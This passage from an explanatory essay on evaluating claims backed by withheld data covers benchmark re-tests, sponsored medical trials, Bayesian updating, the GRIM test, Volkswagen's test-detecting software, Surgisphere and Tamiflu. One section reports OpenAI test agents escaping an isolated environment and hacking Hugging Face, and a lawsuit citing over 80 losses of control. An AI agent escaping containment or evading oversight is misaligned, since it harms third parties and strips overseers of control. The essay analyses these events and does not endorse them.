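| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is probably rare. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the other seven developers' scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, at least six of seven would be higher about one time in 16, so developers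 may exaggerate slightly. For any single model, the comparison could have missed an exaggeration of four to six points.

GPQA Diamond is a favourable case because anyone can send the same questions to the model and count the right answers, so a developer that exaggerates can expect somebody to notice. Meta's GPQA Diamond score for Llama 4 Maverick was within the margin of error, although Meta had entered a specially customized Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena.

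The test is also simple to run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that Epoch's staff tried different prompts and settings with one of OpenAI's models and got scores from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix bugs in real software, results depend much more on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, so an honest developer and an honest checker could easily disagree by that much.

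Developers' scores and independent results can differ on GPQA Diamond too. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings. This model is missing from the table because Epoch AI included only the best-performing model it had tested from each developer.

Repeating a public test can't show whether a developer trained its model on the questions, because a model that has memorized the answers will score well no matter who runs the test. *How We Built This* acknowledges this limit. It describes a larger comparison of developers' and independent scores up to March 2026, and reports a typical gap of only 0.2 points. However, it names no authors, and the comparison covers just 15 tests and relied on an AI model to match up the scores.

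Most scores are never measured a second time. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in how they ran the tests could explain many of these gaps.

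The same problem affects SWE-Bench Pro, a harder programming test. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming tools, gives 80.0% as the highest score a developer has reported and about 59% to 61% as the highest the company Scale has measured. The two figures may come from different models with different tools, so the gap does not measure exaggeration.

The chatbot company's 98% comes from a secret test that nobody else can repeat, so the GPQA comparison is probably too generous a base rate for judging that figure.

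### Checks on medical trials

Medicine has a longer record of research by interested parties. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to produce results that favoured the sponsor's product (margin of error 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of 100 other studies favoured the product, about 76 of 100 sponsored ones would.

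Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions, and their conclusions matched their results less often. But they did no worse on the standard checks of research quality, and did better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment), so a reader who checked only the methods would have missed the difference. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

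If bias caused the whole difference, about 21% of the favourable results in sponsored studies would be due to sponsorship. The true share may be lower, because companies may prefer to fund trials of products they expect to succeed. Sponsorship doesn't always inflate the measured effect. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger effects in the independent animal studies of these cholesterol drugs. Even so, 18 of the 19 sponsored papers had favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 independent ones.

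To find out how often trials reach wrong conclusions, somebody has to go back to the patients' records. *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (Ebrahim et al., 2014) found 37 published reanalyses of this kind. Thirteen (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original trial about who should receive the treatment. Nine of the 13 concluded that more patients should be treated, so the original researchers had not simply oversold their treatments. Only five of the 37 came from entirely independent researchers.

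The 35% is probably too high as a base rate because journals have little interest in a reanalysis that agrees with the original. Conger (2014), in *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers*, quotes the senior researcher, John Ioannidis, as saying that the figure "may be partly an artifact".

Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, avoided this problem by choosing trials at random. They asked sponsors for the patient data from 62 of the 292 main trials behind medicines that the EU approved from 2017 to 2019, and received it for ten, typically after about eight months. A researcher who had not seen the published results reanalysed all ten and reached the same conclusions as the sponsors.

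But the sponsors decided whether to share their data, and those with reliable results may have been more willing. Across all 62 trials, the pass rate could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. The ten shared trials all passed, but they are a small sample even of sponsors that share. If only 74% of such sponsors' results held up, all ten would still pass about one time in 20.

*Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues, 2018) studied trials from two journals that require authors to share their data. Only 17 of 37 trials had data available, and the researchers could reproduce 14 of those 17, according to *The academic impact of Open Science*.

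These reanalyses took the patients' records as given, so they could miss invented data. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, looked for false data in 526 trials submitted to the journal he helped to edit. He found it in 67 of the 153 trials (44%) for which he had a spreadsheet with each patient's data, but in 6 of the 373 (2%) for which he had only the paper and its summary figures. He counted copied data, impossible values and wrong calculations as false, so some cases may have been honest mistakes. He judged 40 of the 153 trials fatally flawed.

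At first Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious, which would make false data seem more common than they are. In 2019 the journal began asking for them routinely from the seven countries that submitted the most papers. His figures imply that he then found false data in 59 of 137 spreadsheets, or 43%, so asking only for suspicious trials' spreadsheets explains little of the 44%, though the choice of countries may explain some. Across all submissions, with or without spreadsheets, the share in which he found false data rose from 4% before the change to 29% after it. Unless the papers suddenly became much worse, he had been missing most of the false data.

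A summary that looks fine is not very reassuring. Suppose 29% of trials contain false data, and reading the summary lets you detect one in 20 of those. A trial whose summary looks fine still has a 28% chance of containing false data.

Carlisle made these judgements alone, knowing who the authors were, and accepted that personal bias might have affected them. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) reviewed 209 of the later submissions in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*. The journal's checks had found problems serious enough to justify retraction in 35 of them, and patient-level data were available for all 35. The review relied on those checks, so it does not independently confirm Carlisle's judgement.

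### Putting numbers on the 98% claim

None of these base rates comes from secret safety tests, and they conflict. Suppose the reader starts with a prior of 50% that the claim is true, where "true" means that a careful outsider with full access would also get about 98%.

The reader then estimates how likely the company would be to make this claim if it were true, and if it were false. If those figures are 90% and 30%, the likelihood ratio is 3, and by Bayes' rule the reader's belief rises from 50% to 75%. But a company with a strong incentive and little chance of being caught might be 80% likely to make the claim even if it were false. The ratio is then 1.125, and the reader's belief rises only from 50% to 53%.

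The reader can check these guesses against how often similar companies announce good news. After hearing good news, a reader's belief in the claim can't be higher than their prior belief divided by the share of such companies that announce good news. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone, or 92%. If a reader's prior belief in a product is 50%, hearing that another such trial favoured its sponsor could raise it to at most 50 ÷ 92, or 54%. The 92% may be too high for trials in general, because the study covered the most cited trials and researchers may cite successes more often. A prior above 50% may also be justified if companies fund large trials only for promising products.

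Now suppose an outside assessor examines the chatbot company's data and confirms the claim. If the assessor confirms 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 4.5, and belief rises from 53% to about 84%. If the assessor instead confirms 60% of false claims, perhaps because the company chooses what the assessor sees, belief rises only to about 63%. If the stricter assessor had not confirmed the claim, belief would have fallen from 53% to about 12%.

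The next table starts from the 84% result and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value used | Range tried | Resulting belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50% | 25% to 75% | 63% to 94% |
| Company makes the claim if true | 90% | 80% to 100% | 82% to 85% |
| Company makes the claim if false | 80% | 90% down to 30% | 82% to 93% |
| Assessor confirms the claim if true | 90% | 70% to 100% | 80% to 85% |
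| Assessor confirms the claim if false | 20% | 60% down to 5% | 63% to 95% |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the prior probability that the claim is true and from how often the assessor would confirm a false claim. Whether the assessor would confirm 90% or 100% of true claims matters much less. The most useful single question about the assessor is therefore how often it has rejected a company's figure.

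### When the reporter may be unreliable

The 90% and 30% in this calculation combine two separate guesses, one about whether the company is reliable and another about what it would say if it weren't. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann separated them in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their basic model, a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable one pays no attention to the truth and makes the claim with some fixed probability *a*. If *r* is the probability that the source is reliable, then:

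likelihood ratio = 1 + *r* ÷ [(1 − *r*) × *a*]

With *r* at 60% and *a* at 75%, the ratio is 3, the same as for the company that makes the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. Imagine 100 such companies, half of them with good safeguards. Of the 60 reliable companies, the 30 with good safeguards make the claim. Of the 40 unreliable ones, 30 make it, and 15 of those are right. The claim is therefore true for 45 of the 60 companies that make it, or 75%.

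Only 30 of those 60 companies are reliable. The claim therefore raises the reader's belief in the safeguards from 50% to 75% but lowers their trust in the company from 60% to 50%. Unreliable companies make flattering claims more often than reliable ones do, so a flattering claim is slight evidence that the company is unreliable. The other 40 companies admit to poor safeguards, and 30 of them are reliable, so an admission raises trust to 75%.

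An implausible claim damages trust much more. If only 10 of the 100 companies had good safeguards, 6 reliable companies and 30 unreliable ones would make the claim. The claim would then have a 25% chance of being true, and the company making it would have only a 17% chance of being reliable.

A real company can be a mix of these two kinds. It may report its speed tests honestly and its safety tests carelessly, so *r* should describe its reliability on the kind of claim in question.

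### Repeated claims and agreement among experts

If the chatbot company gives the 98% figure in a press release, a technical report and an interview, the likelihood ratio of 3 still applies only once and the belief stays at 75%, because a company that has published a false figure will usually repeat it. Applying the ratio three times would wrongly raise the belief to 96%. News stories that copy the press release also add no evidence.

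A second good result from the company could raise belief in its claim further. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, if an unreliable company's second result is good 75% of the time, whatever its first result was, two good results from the same company raise belief to 79%. One good result from each of two equally trustworthy but independent sources raises it to 90%. If an unreliable company always announces a second good result after a first, the second adds nothing, and belief stays at the 75% reached after the first.

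Bovens and Hartmann also found that two reports from one source can sometimes be better evidence than one report from each of two sources, because consistent answers can make the source look more reliable. But this happens only if the source, when unreliable, would make the claim less than half the time. A party with something to sell is likely to make it more often.

A reader who can't follow the technical argument may have to rely on experts who disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman described five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to decide between them. The table applies these to a dispute between the chatbot company and an outside critic.

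| Goldman's evidence | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments on each side | Whether each side answers the other's specific objections | A skilled speaker can make a weak case sound strong |
| Agreement from other experts | Whether people who ran their own tests agree | They may be relying on the company's figures |
| Other experts' view of the two sides, including their credentials | Whether specialists in AI testing respect their work | A respected team can still get one test wrong |
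| Interests and biases | Who pays each side, and what each gains | Both may have something to gain |
| Past record | How each side's earlier claims did when somebody checked them | A good record on public tests may not carry over to secret ones |

Goldman argued that agreement from more experts doesn't always add evidence. If a follower accepts whatever a guru believes, whether it is true or false, the follower's agreement adds no evidence, and neither does that of a thousand such followers. But experts don't have to be completely independent. An expert who starts from the company's figure but would probably have noticed a mistake still adds some evidence by agreeing.

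A layperson can judge an expert's past record without understanding the expert's methods. Goldman's example was the prediction of an eclipse, which anyone in the right place can check on the day, even though few people could have calculated it. Similarly, a customer who can't assess the company's grading software can check whether the company's last chatbot worked as promised.

### Whether evidence of evidence is evidence

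The company has in effect told the public that it has evidence for its safeguards without showing it. The philosopher Richard Feldman has defended the principle that "evidence of evidence is evidence". If he is right, the existence of the test results is some reason to believe the 98% figure, even if nobody else sees them. That reason could still be weak, or other evidence could outweigh it.

In *Evidence of Evidence Is Not (Necessarily) Evidence* (2012), Branden Fitelson objected that evidence for one claim isn't always evidence for a second claim that the first supports. Suppose somebody draws a card from a full pack and says that it is black. This doubles the chance that it is the ace of spades, and the ace of spades is an ace. But the chance that the card is an ace is still one in 13.

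The principle is still unreliable when a company has many tests to choose from, even if it is restated to be about whether any evidence for the claim exists rather than one particular piece. Suppose a company with good safeguards passes 18 of its 20 tests and a company with poor safeguards passes 6. Both can truthfully say they have evidence that their safeguards work, so that statement has a likelihood ratio of 1. If each had run only one of these tests, chosen at random, the good company would have passed 90% of the time and the poor one 30%, so a pass would have had a likelihood ratio of 3.

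The chatbot company's statement that it has a test result supports the 98% figure only to the extent that a company with worse safeguards would have struggled to get such a result.

### Stating the result

An answer of 84% is more precise than the guesses behind it allow, so the reader should give a range. Using the worst value of every input in the sensitivity table gives a belief of 26%, and using the best gives more than 99%. That range is too wide to be useful, and few people would defend all the extreme values together.

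A better range comes from values that the reader would actually defend. Suppose these are a prior of 40% to 60%, a 60% to 90% chance that the company would make the claim if it were false, and a 10% to 40% chance that the assessor would confirm a false claim. Belief then runs from 60% to 95%. The reader could write:

"We think there is about an 84% chance that an outsider with full access would also find that the chatbot blocks about 98% of harmful requests. Reasonable assumptions put that chance anywhere from 60% to 95%. The estimate depends most on how often this assessor confirms false claims, which we had to guess."

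The reader should also estimate what is likely if the claim is false. If the alternative is that the safeguards block 85% of harmful requests, 150 out of 1,000 get through instead of 20. Even a reader who gives the claim an 84% chance of being true should then expect about 41 to get through (0.84 × 20 + 0.16 × 150), about twice as many as the company's figure implies.

Whether 84% is high enough depends on the decision. Buying the chatbot makes sense if the probability that the claim is true is greater than:

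loss if false ÷ (gain if true + loss if false)

An office that would gain $30,000 if the claim is true and lose $30,000 if it is false needs the claim to be more than 50% likely, so it can buy the chatbot even at the bottom of the range. A crisis line for teenagers that would gain $10,000 but could lose $990,000 needs more than 99%, so it should not rely on the claim. A school that would gain $10,000 or lose $40,000 needs more than 80%, which falls inside the range, so it should find out more before deciding. If the school learned that the assessor confirms only 10% of false claims, the range would narrow to between 86% and 95%, and the school could go ahead.

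## Testing the claim without the data

If the school needs more evidence about the 98% figure, it can look for some without the company's help. It can check whether the published numbers are possible, test the chatbot itself, look for other things that should happen if the claim is true, or learn from employees and court cases.

### Impossible numbers

Suppose 20 people rate a chatbot from 1 to 5 in whole numbers, and the company reports an average of 3.48. The ratings add up to a whole number, so their average must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50. No set of 20 ratings gives 3.48, so the company has made a mistake somewhere.

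Brown and Heathers introduced this check in *The GRIM test* (2016). GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". They looked at 260 psychology articles and could test 71, about half of which contained at least one impossible average. Nine research teams then supplied their data, and Brown and Heathers confirmed at least one reporting error in every case.

The test also works on percentages, according to *GRIM*, scrutiny's guide to software that runs it. If the chatbot company tested 75 requests, it could not have blocked 98% of them, because 73 out of 75 rounds to 97% and 74 rounds to 99%. *GRIMMER basics*, also from scrutiny, describes a related test, GRIMMER, which checks standard deviations. For example, five whole-number ratings that average 3 can have a standard deviation of 0.71 or 1.00, but not 0.80.

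An impossible average shows that there is an error but not what caused it. The company may, for example, have misprinted the number of people who rated the chatbot, since 21 ratings totalling 73 would average 3.48. A possible average is even weaker evidence. With 20 ratings, one in five averages with two decimal places is possible, so somebody who made up an average at random would pass the test 20% of the time. Somebody who made up the 20 ratings and then averaged them correctly would always pass. With 100 or more ratings, every average with two decimal places is possible, so the test can't rule any of them out.

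Larger samples need other checks, such as whether the parts agree with the total. Suppose the company reports that it blocked 99% of 1,200 English requests, 94% of 800 Spanish ones, and 98% overall. The parts add up to 1,940 out of 2,000, or 97%, and rounding can't account for the difference. The reader can also check whether the company could have done the work it describes. If four employees graded 20,000 replies by hand in a week, each graded 5,000, which at two minutes per reply would take 167 of the week's 168 hours.

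Comparing documents can also expose mistakes. A company may give one figure in a press release and another in a contract or a report to investors. The two figures may cover different dates or versions, so the reader should ask about the difference before assuming either is false.

### Independent measurement

A careful company can pass all these checks with a false figure, so it is better to measure the same thing independently. This is how outsiders discovered that Volkswagen's diesel cars were breaking US pollution limits.

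US regulators certified cars using a laboratory test, in which each car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesels passed. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on real roads. The ICCT expected the cars to be clean, and hoped the results would show European governments that diesels could meet strict limits.

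The university's engineers connected portable instruments to the exhaust pipes and drove the cars around California, and drove one, a Volkswagen Passat, to Seattle and back. The Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit except on hilly rural roads. When the engineers tested the two Volkswagens on rollers in the California regulator's laboratory, both passed.

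The laboratory results made it unlikely that the two cars were broken, and the BMW's results made it unlikely that the roads or instruments were to blame. But the engineers had tested only three cars, and their measurements didn't show why the Volkswagens behaved differently on the road. After the ICCT published the results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars for a software update that December, but California's regulator tested updated cars and found they still emitted too much.

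Independent measurement had revealed the discrepancy, but Volkswagen did not explain it until regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels for sale without an explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software recognized the laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

Volkswagen's laboratory results were real, and anyone who repeated the test would have confirmed them. The engineers found the problem by measuring the cars under conditions Volkswagen had not planned for. Similarly, someone checking the 98% figure should write new requests that resemble ordinary messages, and also repeat the company's test if possible.

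The engineers could get the cars without Volkswagen's permission. An unreleased AI model usually runs only on its developer's computers, so outsiders can't test it unless the developer lets them. After release, anyone with an account can send it requests, and outsiders can repeat public tests, as Epoch AI has done for many models.

A teacher who sent 200 harmful requests of her own would expect about 4 to succeed if the safeguards block 98%, and about 30 if they block 85%. If 30 succeeded, that might be because her requests are harder to block than the company's. She could check this by sending the same requests to an older chatbot whose safeguards outsiders have already measured.

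Even after a release, outsiders can't test a version the developer keeps internal, and the developer can change the public version without telling them. The developer may also forbid outside testing or close testers' accounts. The teacher should therefore read the terms of use before testing, and record the date and version with her results.

### Predictions that can fail

If nobody can measure the thing itself, the reader can ask what else should be visible if the claim is true, and by when.

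| Claim | What should follow if it is true | By when | Why it might not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factory halved its emissions by burning less coal | Coal deliveries fall | Within a few months | The factory is building up a stockpile |
| A new drug worked in a large final trial | The company applies for approval | Within a year or two | The market is too small to be worth the cost |
| A chatbot blocks 98% of harmful requests | Outside testers seldom get harmful answers | Within months of release | The testers use much harder requests than the company did |

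The reader should write the prediction down before the results come in, because people can easily persuade themselves afterwards that they had expected whatever happened. For the chatbot, the reader might write on 1 April:

We think there is a 75% chance that the 98% claim is true. If an independent group tests at least 500 single English messages on the consumer site and publishes the results by 30 June, we predict that the first group to do so will find that the chatbot blocks at least 95% of them. We think this result is 80% likely if the claim is true and 20% likely if it is false. If nobody publishes such a test by then, we will keep our estimate at 75%.

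If the prediction comes true, the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20, or 4, and belief in the claim rises from 75% to 92%. If the group finds a lower rate, the ratio is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25, and belief falls to 43%. "The chatbot will prove to be safe" is a poor prediction because it has no date and nobody could agree on whether it had failed. "The company will sign up more customers by June" has a date, but it is about equally likely to come true whether the safeguards are good or bad, so it would hardly change anyone's belief.

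The reader also has to decide in advance what would count as a result. Without the minimum of 500 messages, supporters and critics could each cite a test of 20 messages that favored their side.

### Employees as sources

A company's employees may be able to see discarded test runs that outsiders can only guess at. But an employee who talks about them may be fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish staff for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, but protection usually depends on what the employee reports and to whom. For example, California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects staff who manage the most serious safety risks at large AI developers if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager with the power to act. Whistleblower laws may not protect an employee who tells a journalist or an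 outside researcher that the company published the best of five test runs.

An insider's account is most useful when the insider saw the events directly and can produce documents. Insiders can also be interested parties, especially if they have lost their jobs. A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard their accounts can be to judge.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. A few weeks after they published their report, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation and that Korbak had been METR's main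 technical contact.

OpenAI said that the three had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff examined their phones and found some of the three had used disappearing messages in their chats with that person. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote of a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had described.

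The researchers deny leaking. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given access for her work and had asked the IT department to remove it. METR declined to comment, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

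OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, so it is in effect making another claim about withheld data. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, but that reason would apply whether its evidence was strong or weak. The disappearing messages might have settled part of the dispute, but people also set messages to disappear for innocent reasons. Both accounts could also be partly true, because a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against its critics.

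The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI had not done so by November, when it announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements don't show why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, particularly as it was under political pressure by then. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in late October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

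According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". If they are right, a lack of complaints from OpenAI's staff is weaker evidence that its published figures are sound, whatever the reason for the dismissals. None of this shows that OpenAI published false data.

### Lawsuits as sources

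A court can make a company answer questions it would otherwise ignore. Before a US civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. Government investigators can also legally demand documents or testimony by issuing a subpoena. But a judge may keep the documents confidential, and the two sides may settle before the public learns anything. Courts also decide only what they need to, which is partly why the Twitter cases never produced an agreed figure for the share of accounts that were fake.

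California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in autumn 2026 and sued it on 16 November. He accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

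No court has ruled on these allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", a phrase that could suggest the others were similar. To interpret the number, a reader would need to know what counted as losing control and how many tests OpenAI ran.

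The number itself is probably accurate. OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failures to an investigator, and Bonta would damage his own case if he misquoted an answer that OpenAI could produce in court. But Bonta has an incentive to describe the incidents in the most alarming way.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), while Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively.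 If the case continues, a judge can order OpenAI to answer the questions.

### Surgisphere

In 2020 outsiders discredited a major medical study in less than two weeks without seeing its data. On 22 May the *Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a study of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that doctors were trying against Covid-19. It covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. Of the patients who received hydroxychloroquine alone, 18% died in hospital, compared with 9% of those who received neither drug. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers estimated that the risk of death was about a third higher with hydroxychloroquine. Within days, the World Health Organization (WHO) paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial.

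The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company that sold data analysis. Its founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors. Surgisphere stood to gain from the publicity, and it said agreements with the hospitals prevented it from sharing their data. The other three authors had not seen the raw data.

Readers soon found numbers that looked wrong. The study included 73 deaths in Australian hospitals up to 21 April, but the *Guardian* reported that the whole country had recorded only 67 by then. Surgisphere said it had put an Asian hospital in the wrong group, and the *Lancet* published a correction that left the main findings unchanged. That explanation was plausible, so the discrepancy alone did not show that the database was unreliable.

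On 28 May James Watson, a statistician, and more than 100 other researchers raised other problems in an open letter to the authors and the *Lancet*. If the African figures were right, hospitals working with Surgisphere had treated nearly a quarter of the continent's recorded Covid patients and seen 40% of its deaths. All those hospitals would also have needed detailed electronic records, which seemed unlikely. Patients on different continents were suspiciously similar in their other illnesses and smoking habits. The average doses of hydroxychloroquine were higher than US regulators recommended, although most of the patients were in North America.

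Watson and colleagues asked for an independent check of the analysis and for totals from each hospital, which would have revealed much less about patients than individual records. Anyone could also test the claim by calling hospitals, because those that had shared thousands of records should have heard of Surgisphere. The *Guardian* contacted seven large hospitals in Melbourne and Sydney, and all denied any involvement.

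Desai's co-authors arranged for independent reviewers to examine the database. Surgisphere refused to give the reviewers the full data, its contracts with hospitals or a complete audit report, again citing confidentiality. By then this was a poor excuse. Confidentiality might have justified withholding patients' records, but it was hard to believe that none of the 671 hospitals would confirm that it had taken part.

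On 4 June, 13 days after publication, the three co-authors retracted the *Lancet* study because they could no longer vouch for the data. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another study based on Surgisphere's database the same day. The WHO had already decided to resume its trial. The retractions removed any reason to rely on Surgisphere's data, though they didn't establish whether the company had invented the data.

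They were not evidence that hydroxychloroquine worked, either. In a large randomized trial in Britain, 27% of patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those given only usual care, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

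## Getting the data released, or the claim proved without release

The researchers who doubted Surgisphere's study asked for totals from each hospital rather than patients' records. The chatbot company also has options between announcing only the 98% figure and publishing all its data.

### Degrees of disclosure

Each degree of disclosure in the table lets readers detect different problems with the 98% figure.

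| What the company releases | Invention | Selective reporting | Misleading wording | Sincere error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | Only if the number is impossible | No | No | No |
| Full table of results, with counts | If the parts don't add up | If the table covers every run and version | Often | Seldom |
| Method and code | If outsiders repeat the test and get a very different result | If they include a dated plan | Usually | Often, such as a bug in the grading software |
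| Record-level data: every request, reply and grade | Often | Not if the company leaves out whole runs | Usually | Usually, because outsiders can regrade the replies |
| Supervised access to the company's records | Usually | Usually, if the inspector can search the logs freely | Usually | Usually, if the inspector can rerun the test |

A small release can be more useful than a large one. A list of five scores would show that the company ran five tests, while all 2,000 replies from its best test would not. Record-level data are better for detecting fabrication, as Carlisle found when he checked medical trials.

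IQWiG, the German institute that assesses drugs, compared how completely three kinds of document report clinical trials. It checked each document for 12 items, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments and what side effects they had. According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, clinical study reports, the long reports that companies write for regulators, gave complete information on 90% of the items, compared with 51% for entries in public registers and 46% for journal articles. IQWiG did not have all three documents for every trial, so differences between the trials may explain part of the gap.

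Fuller disclosure can also help the company. *Diclofenac Potassium in Acute Postoperative Pain and Dysmenorrhoea* compared study reports averaging 181 pages with published versions averaging 13. The published versions left out details of the methods, which made the trials look more open to bias than they were.

### Data available "on request"

Researchers often promise to share their data with anyone who asks. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak tested this promise in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, using articles that 333 open-access journals had published in January 2019. They requested the data for 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share it. According to the results quoted in Meta-Research Center's *Promised Data Unavailable?*, 93% declined or did not reply, and 6.8% sent the data.

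Only 14% of the authors replied, and about half of those sent data, so their promises to share it were almost useless to readers. Most of those who didn't reply probably had nothing to hide. Some may have changed jobs, lost the files or ignored an email from strangers.

Promises to post data publicly were kept somewhat more often. Of 7,750 biomedical papers, 9% promised to make all their data public and 3% did so, according to Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told*. Requiring data sharing also seems to help, since Naudet and colleagues found data available for nearly half of the trials they checked in journals that required it.

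If the chatbot company offers its test set to "qualified researchers", a reader should ask how many have applied, how many have received it, and how long they waited. The reader should treat the data as withheld until somebody has received them.

### Tamiflu

Governments spent heavily on Tamiflu, a flu drug made by Roche, because they expected it to prevent complications and keep people out of hospital. The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth before the 2009 pandemic. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traces most of these expectations to one 2003 paper that combined ten of Roche's own trials. Journals had published only two of the ten in full.

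The FDA, which knew of the same trials, had already concluded that they did not show that Tamiflu reduced complications, and it made Roche say so on the label. Anyone who compared the label with the 2003 paper could have seen a discrepancy that needed explaining.

In 2009 the researchers updating a review of flu drugs for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, asked Roche for its trial data. They didn't have the protocols or full results, and didn't know how many trials there were. That December, Roche publicly promised full reports on ten trials "within the coming days". Over the next year and a half it sent about 3,200 pages, which were only part of those reports.

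Roche's reasons for withholding the rest kept changing. It said that another group was doing a similar analysis, that the reviewers had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement, that they might not be independent, and that they already had everything they needed. The agreement would have required the reviewers to keep both the data and the agreement's existence secret. Roche also cited patient confidentiality, but this could not justify withholding a trial's protocol, which contains no patients' details.

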